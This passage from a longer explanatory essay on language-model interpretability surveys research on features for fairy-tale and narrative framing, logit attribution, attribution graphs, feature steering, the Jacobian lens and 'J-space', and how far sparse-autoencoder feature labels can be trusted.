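Here a₁ is the weight on the first token, and v₁ is what the head reads from that token's activations. Suppose the word "time" in the opening has an activation of 5 along a fairy-tale direction. If a head copies this direction unchanged and puts a weight of 0.3 on "time" while processing "woodcutter", it adds 1.5 to the activation along that direction at "woodcutter". Later tokens can then get the fairy-tale signal from either word. Words such as "castle" can add to it, so a model could recognise a fairy tale without the usual opening, though only after reading some of it.

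Attention works this way in general, but its role in carrying a fairy-tale framing is an inference. There is broader evidence that a token's activations have a lot in common with those of earlier tokens. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) approximated each token's activation vector as a weighted sum of the vectors before it, in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The vectors of the preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80 percent of the variance. In Llama, where each vector has 4,096 numbers, 500 random directions would explain only about 12 percent (500 / 4,096).

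They also trained an autoencoder that splits each vector into a part predictable from the earlier text and a part that is new. On simple stories, the predictable part made up 76 percent of the activations' size but explained only 11 percent of their variance, while the new part explained 64 percent. Much of the predictable part may therefore be common to all texts and carry no information about framing.

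### Looking for features that persist

A standard sparse autoencoder treats every token separately, so nothing in its training favours features that stay active throughout a passage. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, added such a preference for a fifth of the features. For each token, the added penalty is roughly

penalty = −ln(exp(s) / (exp(s) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …))

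where s is the similarity between the feature activations at this token and at the previous one, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the similarities to tokens from other texts. With only one other text, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.37. If the features change so much from one token to the next that both similarities are 0.1, the penalty is 0.69. The comparison with other texts matters because without it, features that were always active in the same way would have the lowest penalty.

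The team tested the method on a text that joined a passage of Newton's *Principia* in Latin, a genetics question and part of the Bhagavad Gita in English. The most active features changed at the boundaries between passages. With a Matryoshka autoencoder, which has no such penalty, they changed at almost every token. This smoothness is partly due to the training, which rewards it. Exam questions provide stronger evidence, because the persistent features grouped them by subject without subject labels in training. The method should make a fairy-tale framing easy to find, but these tests covered topics rather than framings.

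A simpler approach is to average the activations over a whole passage before looking for features. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes preliminary work on turn-averaged sparse autoencoders, trained on the residual stream averaged over all the tokens in one conversation turn. Averaging favours features that persist. If a 100-token story activates an opening-phrase feature at 20 on only four tokens and a framing feature at 2 on every token, the opening-phrase feature averages 0.8 and the framing feature averages 2.

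The researchers trained one autoencoder of each kind on activations from Qwen 2.5 7B and compared them on a short exchange in which a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and an AI assistant answers 95 (the right answer is 88). The ordinary autoencoder's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A Claude model asked to pick the right turn out of ten by its features succeeded 74 percent of the time with turn-averaged features and 95 percent with ordinary ones, which often reveal specific words. But it preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77 percent of the time. The loss of detail may be acceptable for studying framing, although an average can't show where in a text the framing changes, as when a newspaper article quotes a fairy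 tale.

### Features that track how story-like a text is

The closest thing to a direct test of framing is a study of narrativity, the degree to which a text is like a story. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, score it as the average of three ratings from 1 to 5:

narrativity = (agency + event sequence + world) / 3

A passage scores high on agency if it follows one or two characters, on event sequence if one thing clearly happens after another, and on world if readers can imagine being there. Language models rated about 13,500 short passages from 18 genres. The team then averaged each feature's activation over each passage and kept the features whose averages rose with narrativity (a rank correlation of at least 0.5). This left 695 features in GPT-2 small, 2,529 in Gemma 2 2B and 1,211 in Llama 3.1 8B.

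The team also gave Gemma and Llama 450 pairs of prompts such as "Write a story about a teacher" and "Write an explanation about a teacher". The selected features were more active while the models wrote stories. Since both prompts in a pair have the same topic, the topic alone can't explain the difference.

Removing the features also made the output less like a story. Three members of the team compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories. In each pair, one story was produced without the selected features and the other without the same number of random features. Without knowing which was which, they found the story without the selected features less story-like in 78 pairs. In one example, the team removed only the features most closely tied to agency and asked for a story about repairing a bicycle. Llama produced general advice that began, "Repairing a bicycle is a task that requires patience". The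 random features weren't matched to the selected ones for how active they were, so removing them may simply have had less effect.

Some of the selected features have little to do with stories. One Gemma feature is labeled "punctuation and sentence endings" and has a correlation of 0.86 with narrativity. Perhaps the stories had shorter sentences, which would make full stops a larger share of their tokens and raise this feature's average.

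Removing attention heads had the smallest effect of all the removals the team tried. This is weak evidence against the idea that attention carries the framing forward, because the team chose heads by the size of their output, and a head could copy different information from stories and explanations without changing the size of its output.

Narrativity also differs from fairy-tale framing. The news report about the lost girl could score high on narrativity because it has a central character and a sequence of events. Among fables, the genre most like fairy tales, the features tracked narrativity only weakly. Correlations were 0.10 to 0.21, compared with 0.34 to 0.45 among historical texts. Fables vary little in narrativity, which makes a high correlation hard to get. Still, these features appear better at separating stories from explanations than at distinguishing kinds of story.

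### Voice, style and emotion

The narrator's voice is part of a fairy tale's framing. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Presa and Oliveira (2026) searched the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B for features of literary style. They took features from a middle layer of each model and sorted what they found into four classes.

| Class | Effect of steering | Examples |
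|---|---|---|
| Naming gates | brings a particular emotion into the text, often by name | anger, awe, boredom |
| Self features | changes the first-person voice | archaic, autobiographical, reverent and grateful |
| Style modulators | changes how the text describes things | showing feelings through bodies and objects instead of naming them |
| Compositional emotions | produces an emotion by raising several features together | joy, adoration |

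Presa and Oliveira searched for emotion features in three stages. They first listed the words that each feature's direction raises most, then had a language model rate how well those words fitted the target emotion. Finally, they steered the model with the best candidates while it wrote a scene, and five other language models chose the scene's main emotion from a list. A scene counted as a success if at least three chose the intended emotion. They found a way to produce all 27 emotions of a standard psychological list in Llama and 23 of them in Gemma.

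Joy was difficult to produce in Llama with a single feature. The successful combination added two directions to the activations h, one from the naming gate for excitement and one from the reverent and grateful self feature:

h′ = h + 8 d(excitement) + 4.5 d(reverence)

where each d has length 1. Five judges each assessed three of the resulting scenes, and all 15 judgments were that the scene mainly expressed joy. Excitement alone produced excitement, and reverence alone produced a reverent tone. Adoration took three features: romance, reverence and the style modulator for showing feelings. This combination succeeded in 12 of 15 judgments, with 3 for joy. Without the style modulator, adoration still got 12, but joy got 8, because this test asked about each emotion separately.

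Some of Presa and Oliveira's results don't fully support their description of these emotions as arising only from combinations. When the judges had to choose one emotion from 15, single features could also produce joy and adoration in Llama, and the combination for adoration succeeded in only one of three scenes. In Gemma, a single feature produced joy. Whether a combination is needed depends on the model and on the question the judges answer.

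The study had no human raters, used only two to seven scenes per setting and compared the results with just two random features. One random feature made Llama's text incoherent, and the judges labelled six of seven scenes "confusion". Presa and Oliveira calculate that judges who chose at random from 15 emotions would pass a scene only about 0.3 percent of the time. But the confusion result shows that the judges' mistakes aren't random, and the calculation doesn't account for how many features and steering strengths the researchers tried.

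None of the four classes is a fairy-tale feature. The nearest match is a self feature with an archaic voice, whose sample output includes "walked among kings and queens". A model could plausibly produce a fairy-tale style by combining such a voice with features for simple language and wonder, as excitement and reverence combined to give joy. The study didn't test this.

### Fiction and fact

Representing whether a text is true can help a model predict the next token. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later in training, it developed a direction that separated true from false, which improved its predictions of later tokens. Representing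 fictional framing could help for the same reason, since a text with one talking animal is likely to contain another.

Fiction isn't the same as falsehood, however. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained probes on 21 models with separate directions for true, false and neither. The last group included well-known fiction, such as the statement that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and statements about made-up places such as Norminsk. The team then relabelled either the fiction or the made-up statements as true, retrained the probe and measured how many real facts it stopped classifying as true:

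retraction rate = facts no longer classified as true / facts classified as true before

They ran a similar test without probes by putting 100 of the fictional or made-up statements in the prompt and asking the model whether a real fact was true. Made-up statements generally disturbed the judgments more than familiar fiction did, and their retraction rates in the prompting test often exceeded 50 percent. A plausible explanation is that the models had learned to separate well-known fiction from fact but had learned nothing about made-up subjects such as Norminsk. The statements had no narrator or story around them, so the study covers fictional status but not other parts of framing.

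Training on novels also changes what a model predicts well. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) compares two versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in hidden words. One was trained on Wikipedia alone and the other on Wikipedia and a collection of books, with 2 billion words for each. The Wikipedia-only model predicted slightly more hidden words correctly, 65 percent against 63, but the paper reports that fiction improved predictions that depend on keeping track of people and their identities. This shows that a model learns something from fiction that it doesn't learn from an encyclopedia, but not which features are responsible.

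### Models trained only on simple stories

Very small models can write coherent text if they learn from simple children's stories, which makes them convenient for studying individual neurons. *TinyStories* (2023) reports preliminary evidence that the neurons and attention heads of such models are easier to interpret than those of larger ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a five-layer model, trained on the same stories, whose neurons respond to grammatical patterns, characters' states and simple narrative conventions. It found the model too small to represent long-range dependencies, which a feature that responds to fairy-tale framing would need.

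These models have a more basic limitation for studying framing. If every training text is a children's story, a feature that separates stories from news reports can't improve the model's predictions, so training doesn't favor learning one.

Labels can have a similar problem. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes a feature that is active at the beginning of children's stories, such as one about a little girl named Lily. The feature consistently activates on the marker that separates one text from the next. A model that reads from left to right processes this marker before the story begins, so the activation there can't depend on whether a story or a news report follows. If someone looks only at stories, a feature for the start of any text will look like one for the start of a story.

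## How do features change the next word a language model writes?

After a language model has read a text, the residual stream at the last token ends as a single long vector, h. The model also has a fixed output direction, u, for every token in its vocabulary. The logit of token t measures how well the two match:

z_t = u_t · h

Since h is the sum of everything the layers have added, each logit is a sum too. A feature with activation f and direction d adds f × d to the stream. If later layers leave that addition alone, its contribution to the logit of token t is

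f × (u_t · d)

This is the feature's direct contribution. It is the same arithmetic as for an image classifier's class scores, with tokens in place of classes.

The formula leaves out normalisation, in which the model rescales h to a standard size just before comparing it with the output directions. Rescaling divides every contribution by the same number, so it changes how far ahead the leading token is but not which token leads.

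### A frog or a baby

Suppose a model has read "The princess leaned down and kissed the", and two features are active at the final word. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Feature | Activation | Added to "frog" per unit | Added to "baby" per unit | Contribution to "frog" | Contribution to "baby" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairy-tale framing | 3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| Things people kiss | 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
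| Score | | | | 2.5 | 1.5 |

If these were the only two tokens, softmax would give "frog" 73 percent. Without the fairy-tale feature, "frog" scores 0.4 and the other token 1.8, which gives "frog" 20 percent. This might happen if the same sentence appeared in a newspaper report about a royal visit to a hospital. The two tokens are equally likely when the fairy-tale feature has an activation of 1.75, and "frog" is less likely than the other token at any lower activation.

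Anyone with the model's weights can calculate u_t · d for every feature and token without running the model. Neuronpedia's lists of the tokens a feature raises and lowers come from this calculation. The lists are most informative for features in the last few layers, because less computation follows those layers.

### When one feature activates another

Features can also affect the next word through other features. Suppose that a later layer of the same invented model has a feature for enchanted animals, with the activation

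enchanted animal = max(0, fairy tale + kissing − 4)

and that each unit of it adds 1.5 to "frog" and nothing to "baby". With the activations in the table, this feature is at 1. The score for "frog" rises to 4.0, and its share of the two rises to 92 percent. Removing the fairy-tale feature now costs "frog" 3.6 points, of which 2.1 are direct and 1.5 come from the enchanted-animal feature, which falls to zero.

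Real models have far too many such connections to follow by hand. An attribution graph is a diagram of the ones that mattered for a single output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one. They begin by training a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the output of the MLP in that layer and every later one:

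predicted MLP output in layer m = D₁ₘa₁ + D₂ₘa₂ + … + Dₘₘaₘ

Here aₖ is the list of feature activations in layer k, and Dₖₘ holds the weights from those features to the output of layer m. Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs much simpler. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder has a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

When the team replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer model with the substitute, the most likely next token matched the original's only about half the time. They had chosen test texts on which the original was right but not very confident, so the figure would probably be higher for words that are easier to predict.

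For each text they study, they therefore add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the real MLP's. They also fix the attention weights and the normalisation at the values from the real run. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that text. It also makes the effect of one feature on another a simple product:

effect of s on t = a_s × w(s → t)

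where a_s is the activation of the earlier feature and w(s → t) is the total weight of all routes from s to t that don't pass through another feature. In the frog example, the arrows into the enchanted-animal feature would have values of 3 and 2.

About a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short text can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps those with the most influence on the output. It typically removes nine tenths of the features, and the graph then explains about a fifth less of the model's behaviour. The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of features, and people sort the important ones into groups by hand.

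Because the graph treats the attention weights as fixed, it shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model's attention went there. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to a feature for writing its first letter in the right place. "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

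The corrected version may also work differently from the original even when their outputs match exactly. Two calculations can give the same output for one text but respond differently to a change. To test a graph, researchers have to change features in the original model and compare the results with what the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could get there by recalling a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or by working out the state first.

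The graph contains both routes. On the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group the team labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. This group and the Texas features together activate features that promote "Austin". The other route connects Dallas to Austin more directly.

The team tested the graph by inhibiting groups of features, which means setting them to a negative multiple of their usual activations. This is a stronger change than ablation. They also replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by tracing the same question about Oakland.

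| Change | What the model then wrote |
|---|---|
| Inhibit Dallas | capitals of other states |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | words that aren't capitals |
| Replace Texas with California | Sacramento |

The effects inside the model also matched the graph. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features lowered the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", while inhibiting the "capital" features did the reverse. The team had chosen the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't have adjusted them to fit the results.

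The method holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so effects on features before that layer are guaranteed to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. The answer "Sacramento" is particularly good evidence, because general damage to the model could easily have prevented "Austin" but would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state that the researchers had put in. Replacing Texas with places that aren't American states sometimes took a larger change, perhaps because their features fit this sequence of steps less well.

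### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Features can also promote a word long before the model writes it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to find the rhyme only at the last word, where features for rhyme and meaning would together make "rabbit" likely.

Instead, the graph led back to the line break, before the model began the second line. The sound of "grab it" had activated rhyme features there, and these had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". To test whether the features for these endings affected the final word, the team lowered both and raised a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the final word's probability only when they did it at the line break.

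The researchers selected both cases from their successes. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined, and attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A graph may fail because the transcoder has no feature for an important step, so the model may have had a plan even if the graph doesn't show one.

### Turning up a feature

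Steering uses the same idea without tracing a particular text. The simplest kind adds the feature's direction d, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream at every token. Clamping sets the feature to a chosen activation regardless of the text. In the frog example, if we ignore the enchanted-animal feature, clamping the fairy-tale feature at 6 instead of 3 would raise the probability of "frog" from 73 to 97 percent.

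The best-known case is the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. In May 2024 Anthropic put a version of the model online for a day with this feature held at a high value. The model brought the bridge into answers on unrelated subjects and sometimes described itself as the bridge. The feature can therefore change what the model writes as well as respond to what it reads. But Anthropic set the feature to 5 to 10 times the highest activation its researchers had observed on ordinary text, so the demonstration doesn't show how much the feature contributes at its usual strength.

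A later replication used an Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With the steering strength α at 8, the model answered "Who are you?" as if it were a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When the user asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8, but at 11 the model mentioned the tower. The best overall strength was about half the typical length of the layer's activation vector. A language model then scored answers to 400 prompts on a scale from 0 to 2. The steered answers averaged 1.03 for including the tower and 0.78 for fluency. When the model was instructed to mention the tower instead, its answers averaged 1.55 for fluency.

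Clamping the feature made the model mention the Eiffel Tower more often than adding to the feature did, without making the answers less fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers at once worked only slightly better than steering one, possibly because the features were largely redundant. Steering with autoencoder features has also been unreliable in other tests.

The sum for the logits suggests why too much steering leads to repetition. If α is very large, αd makes up almost all of h, and normalisation shrinks everything else to nearly nothing, including the model's information about grammar. The tokens that best match d then get the highest logits at every step, whatever the text.

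### Responding to a word or promoting it

A feature that responds to frogs doesn't necessarily make the model write "frog". The word after "frog" is usually a verb such as "jumped", so a feature that is active on "frog" may be most useful for predicting what frogs do. A different feature could be active at "kissed the" in a fairy tale and make "frog" a more likely next word. Someone looking for features by reading the texts that activate them would easily find the first feature but might not recognise the second.

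A sparse autoencoder allows for this difference because its encoder and decoder have separate weights. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as detecting and the decoder as generating. A feature that helps rebuild the activations may not be useful for steering, as *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) notes.

In 2025, Arad and colleagues explicitly distinguished input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text, from output features, which affect the model's writing in ways people can understand. A feature's label usually comes from the texts that activate it, so labels are a better guide to input features than to output features. The Golden Gate Bridge feature evidently acts as both.

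Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, asked a further question: does a feature have the same effect on the next word in every text? They studied autoencoders of three types, each with about 65,000 features, on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they took texts in which it was active and measured

change in logits = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

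Both runs used the autoencoder's reconstruction, so its errors couldn't account for the difference. Removing a feature always changes the layer's activations along the same line, because it subtracts f × d, but the later layers can turn this into a different change in the logits each time. To measure how consistent the logit changes were, the team calculated the average cosine similarity between those from different texts. The average is 1 if the changes all have the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated.

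They expected the answer to depend on what the feature does. Some features, which they call value-like, carry a fixed piece of information, such as that a city is in France. Others, which they call pointer-like, help with an operation whose result depends on the text, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. A copying feature has to make "apple" more likely in one text and "car" more likely in another, so it can be essential without always promoting the same word.

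The pointer-like features were important. In one task, the model had to learn from examples which made-up label went with which trigger words. Removing nine of these features from one autoencoder lowered accuracy from 100 to 18.4 percent, while removing random features that were about as active lowered it to 93.6 percent. But of the 239 pointer-like features the team selected across all tasks and autoencoders (some more than once), only three consistently had an effect in the same direction.

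Most value-like features changed the logits differently in different contexts. Only 25 of about 10,600 changed them in one consistent direction. Another 14 to 36 percent, depending on the type of autoencoder, had effects that stayed within a few directions. Removing a feature for France might raise the logits for the names of other countries in one sentence and for the names of other languages in another.

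How rare consistent features are depends partly on the thresholds that Hoang and colleagues chose. More than half of the value-like features didn't fit any of their categories, and the study used at most 64 texts per feature. Features in later layers might also be more consistent, since less computation follows them. Even so, the results make it risky to summarise a feature by a list of words it promotes. A fairy-tale feature could help to promote different words that all suit a fairy tale, such as "frog" following "kissed the", "time" following "Once upon a" and "after" following "happily ever".

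### The part a model can put into words

The direct formula ignores what later layers do, and an attribution graph covers only one text. The method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, includes later layers but averages their effects over many texts. For each layer, the researchers calculated

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

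The Jacobian J is a table of slopes that shows how a small change in an earlier layer's vector at token t changes the final vector at token t′. The slopes are averaged over 1,000 texts and every pair of tokens in which t′ is the same as t or comes later. Combining J with a token's output direction gives a direction in the earlier layer that, on average, makes the model more likely to write that token now or later.

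The team calls this method the Jacobian lens, and it gives a list of words for each activation vector. From about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end, the words often name things the model is working on but hasn't written. In these layers, about 25 of the directions are meaningfully active at a time. The team calls the part of the activations that these directions describe the J-space, and it accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation.

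The J-space has a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They replaced the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, and the model named rugby. To check that the J-space was responsible, they also represented concepts by average activations, without using the lens, and split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside had only 6 to 7 percent of the variation, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the part outside.

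Exchanging one concept for another also affects reasoning that the model doesn't write down. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and exchanging it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step, such exchanges produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

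Exchanging the hidden step ("spider") took effect earlier than exchanging the answer ("8"), by about 17 percent of the model's depth. If the first exchange changed the answer without changing any reasoning, only because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8", both exchanges should work in the same layers.

In a rhyme experiment, Sonnet 4.5 answered a line ending in "night" with one that ended in "the coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers replaced it with "light", the line ended in "the morning light" instead. The swap also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", so the model was choosing words that led up to the ending.

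### What works without it

Many of a model's abilities don't seem to depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then called the language French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

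Counting characters gave a similar result. Models track the length of a line to decide where to break it, but no numbers appeared in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 did this. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the length, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed one answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't change where the model broke lines. So the model had the count in both cases, but it used the J-space only to report it or work with it.

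To test the whole J-space at once, the team removed the ten most active lens directions at every token over a range of layers. They kept directions for words the model was already likely to write next, since removing those would have interfered with the answer itself. They then compared the altered Sonnet 4.5's performance on 14 tasks with that of the normal Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5. The table shows most of the tasks.

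| Almost unchanged | Fell below Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| multiple-choice questions | questions with a hidden step |
| finding an answer in a passage | trivia questions |
| judging whether a text is positive or negative | summaries and translation |
| judging grammar | analogies |
| picking the odd one out | sonnets and decoding a cipher |

The most extensive removal reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step to nearly zero. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

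The two columns don't divide neatly into "automatic" and "deliberate". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, yet the model got much worse at trivia questions. Choosing a fact from a list may depend on the J-space less than producing it unaided. Harder tasks might also be more sensitive to any damage. The exchanges are better evidence on this point, because each one changes a single concept and should produce a specific new answer.

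Removing part of the J-space had an intermediate effect on stories. In a separate test, it only slightly lowered ratings of the model's stories, but they contained less about what the characters felt and experienced. A fairy tale written this way might still have the princess and frog in the right places but read more like a list of events.

The word "workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised systems at once. The study reports similarities in both function and structure, such as a limited capacity and unusually broad connections to the rest of the model, but takes no position on whether models have experiences. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, see close parallels but also differences. The brain keeps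 information in its workspace through loops of activity, which a transformer largely lacks, and people can usually hold only three or four things in mind. The difference between that limit and the 25 directions is smaller than it appears, since several directions often belong to one idea.

### Repeating the tests on an open model

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed the study at Anthropic's request. He and two colleagues also repeated parts of it on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights are public. They calculated J from 25 texts instead of 1,000. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the results.

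| Test | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Answering in one language with hidden steps in another | worked |
| Texts with typing errors | worked |
| Naming a concept after an exchange | weak effect in the expected direction |
| Keeping a concept in mind when told to | moderate success |
| Factual questions with a hidden step | exchanging the answer worked better than exchanging the hidden step |
| Planning rhymes | failed |
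| Arithmetic with hidden steps | failed |

The result for factual questions matters most. If exchanging "Paris" for another capital works better than exchanging "France" for another country, the model may not be using France as a step. The directions for the two words could just be related. For Claude, the layer comparison was evidence against a similar objection. Nanda's explanation is that Qwen could answer only easy questions, on which the country and the capital are closely linked. The failures with rhymes and arithmetic could also be due to a weaker model or to mistakes in the replication.

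Nanda still finds the evidence for some kind of working memory compelling, and considers the lens a useful but imperfect way to read it. The replication supports the view that a few word-like directions influence what an open model writes, but the evidence that these directions carry the steps of a calculation comes mainly from work on Claude. The lens also can't find concepts that lack a token of their own.

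That limitation led to an unexpected finding about genre. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". After the words "the drummer boy marched in line" and a line break, the lens showed several of these tokens, and soon afterwards "song" or "poem". The words could be ordinary prose, but the line break suggests verse. When Nanda's team added text that made the meaning clear, the phrases were much less prominent and the genre appeared earlier. The model may therefore represent the need to work out what kind of text it is reading.

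Steering against these directions made Qwen worse at recognising puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay. Qwen normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but one steered answer praised the egg as a healthy breakfast. The team used only two prompts of each kind, with 50 answers per prompt, and picked the published examples by hand. They counted only coherent answers that stayed on the subject, which makes it less likely that steering simply damaged the model in general, but doesn't rule it out.

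## How far can a feature and its label be trusted?

A language model wrote the labels for Neuronpedia's cat feature in Llama 3.1 8B and for the two features in the same model that may respond to fairy tales. Anyone who relies on such a label assumes that it fits the feature, and that the feature belongs to the model and isn't an accident of how the autoencoder was trained. Both assumptions fail often enough to need checking.

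### How a feature gets its label

An autoencoder has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models to label them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) follow a common procedure. They collect up to 15 of the texts that activate a feature most and ask GPT-4o-mini to describe what these have in common. A second copy of the model then reads the description and 100 texts. Half of the texts activate the feature, at various strengths, and the other half are random texts that don't. Using only the description, the second copy predicts which texts activate the feature. The label's score is the share of texts it classifies correctly, and guessing would give 0.5.

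A wrong label can score well on this test. The web page *When an LLM reads a sentence, what is really in its "brain"?* shows a GPT-2 feature labelled "cats" that is active on the letters "cat" in "cataracts". Suppose 45 of the 50 activating texts mention cats, five mention cataracts, and the random texts mention neither. A judge using the label "cats" gets only the five cataract texts wrong, so the label scores 0.95. Words such as "catalogue" would expose the mistake, but few random texts contain them.

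Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found similar mistakes in public autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. One feature labelled "references to coffee" is also active on "coffin", because it responds to the token "coff". Another, supposedly about Morocco, responds to "morsel" and "morals". Steering also showed that the coffee feature tracks spelling. After "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the", the model normally wrote about a coffin. With the feature turned down, it used words like "casket" instead, which keep the idea but not the spelling.

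When a label predicts a feature's behavior poorly, a better label can help only if the feature has a consistent pattern. The feature for "coff" behaves consistently, so a better label would predict what it does. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) covered 16,384 features from layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer with the feature that raises "fairytale" and "Märchen". Three interpretability researchers each judged features for about two hours, and a classifier extended their judgments to the rest. Between 45 and 51 percent of features were classed as well explained. Another 5 to 9 percent had a pattern that the labels missed, and 43 to 46 percent seemed to have no coherent pattern.

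These shares are rough. Each researcher gave a final category to only 85 to 106 features by hand and called 18 to 24 percent of those patternless, though the system had chosen the features partly because they were hard to classify. The researchers' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 for agreement with a slower, more careful set of judgments, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29. One of the study's authors made the careful judgments with help from a language model, so they could be wrong too.

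Automatic scores alone identified only 10 percent of the patternless features and classified 58 percent as well explained. The three researchers identified 67 to 87 percent of them in their sessions. A good label score is therefore weak evidence that a feature has one meaning.

### Strong and weak activations

A label written from a feature's 15 strongest examples describes only its strongest activations. The Arabic-script feature mentioned earlier was less specific at weak activations than at strong ones, and Bricken and colleagues warned that "some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations".

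Suppose a cat feature is active on 1,000 tokens. On 100 of them its activation is 10, and the text is always about cats. On the other 900 its activation is 1, and half of those texts are about dogs or fur coats. The label will be "cats", although 45 percent of the active tokens have nothing to do with cats. Weaker activations have less direct effect on the output, and when the tokens are weighted by activation, the unrelated ones account for 24 percent of the total. That is still too much to ignore if someone wants to use the feature as a detector.

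A few features are active on almost every token. Ronge and colleagues list one, labelled as mentions of climate change, that is active on 96.67 percent of tokens. Other features depend on context in ways their labels don't reveal. A feature for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison".

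### A different seed gives different features

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched the features of two autoencoders one to one by the cosine similarity of their directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They counted a feature as shared if it had the same match in both the encoder and the decoder, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each shared 42 percent of them. For Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30 percent. Even with nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features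 in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865. The closest available partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words. If a search for a fairy-tale feature in one autoencoder finds nothing, an autoencoder trained from another seed might still have one.

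The overlap was greater for autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for TopK autoencoders, and it was smaller for larger autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but does not provide a complete list of the features the model uses.

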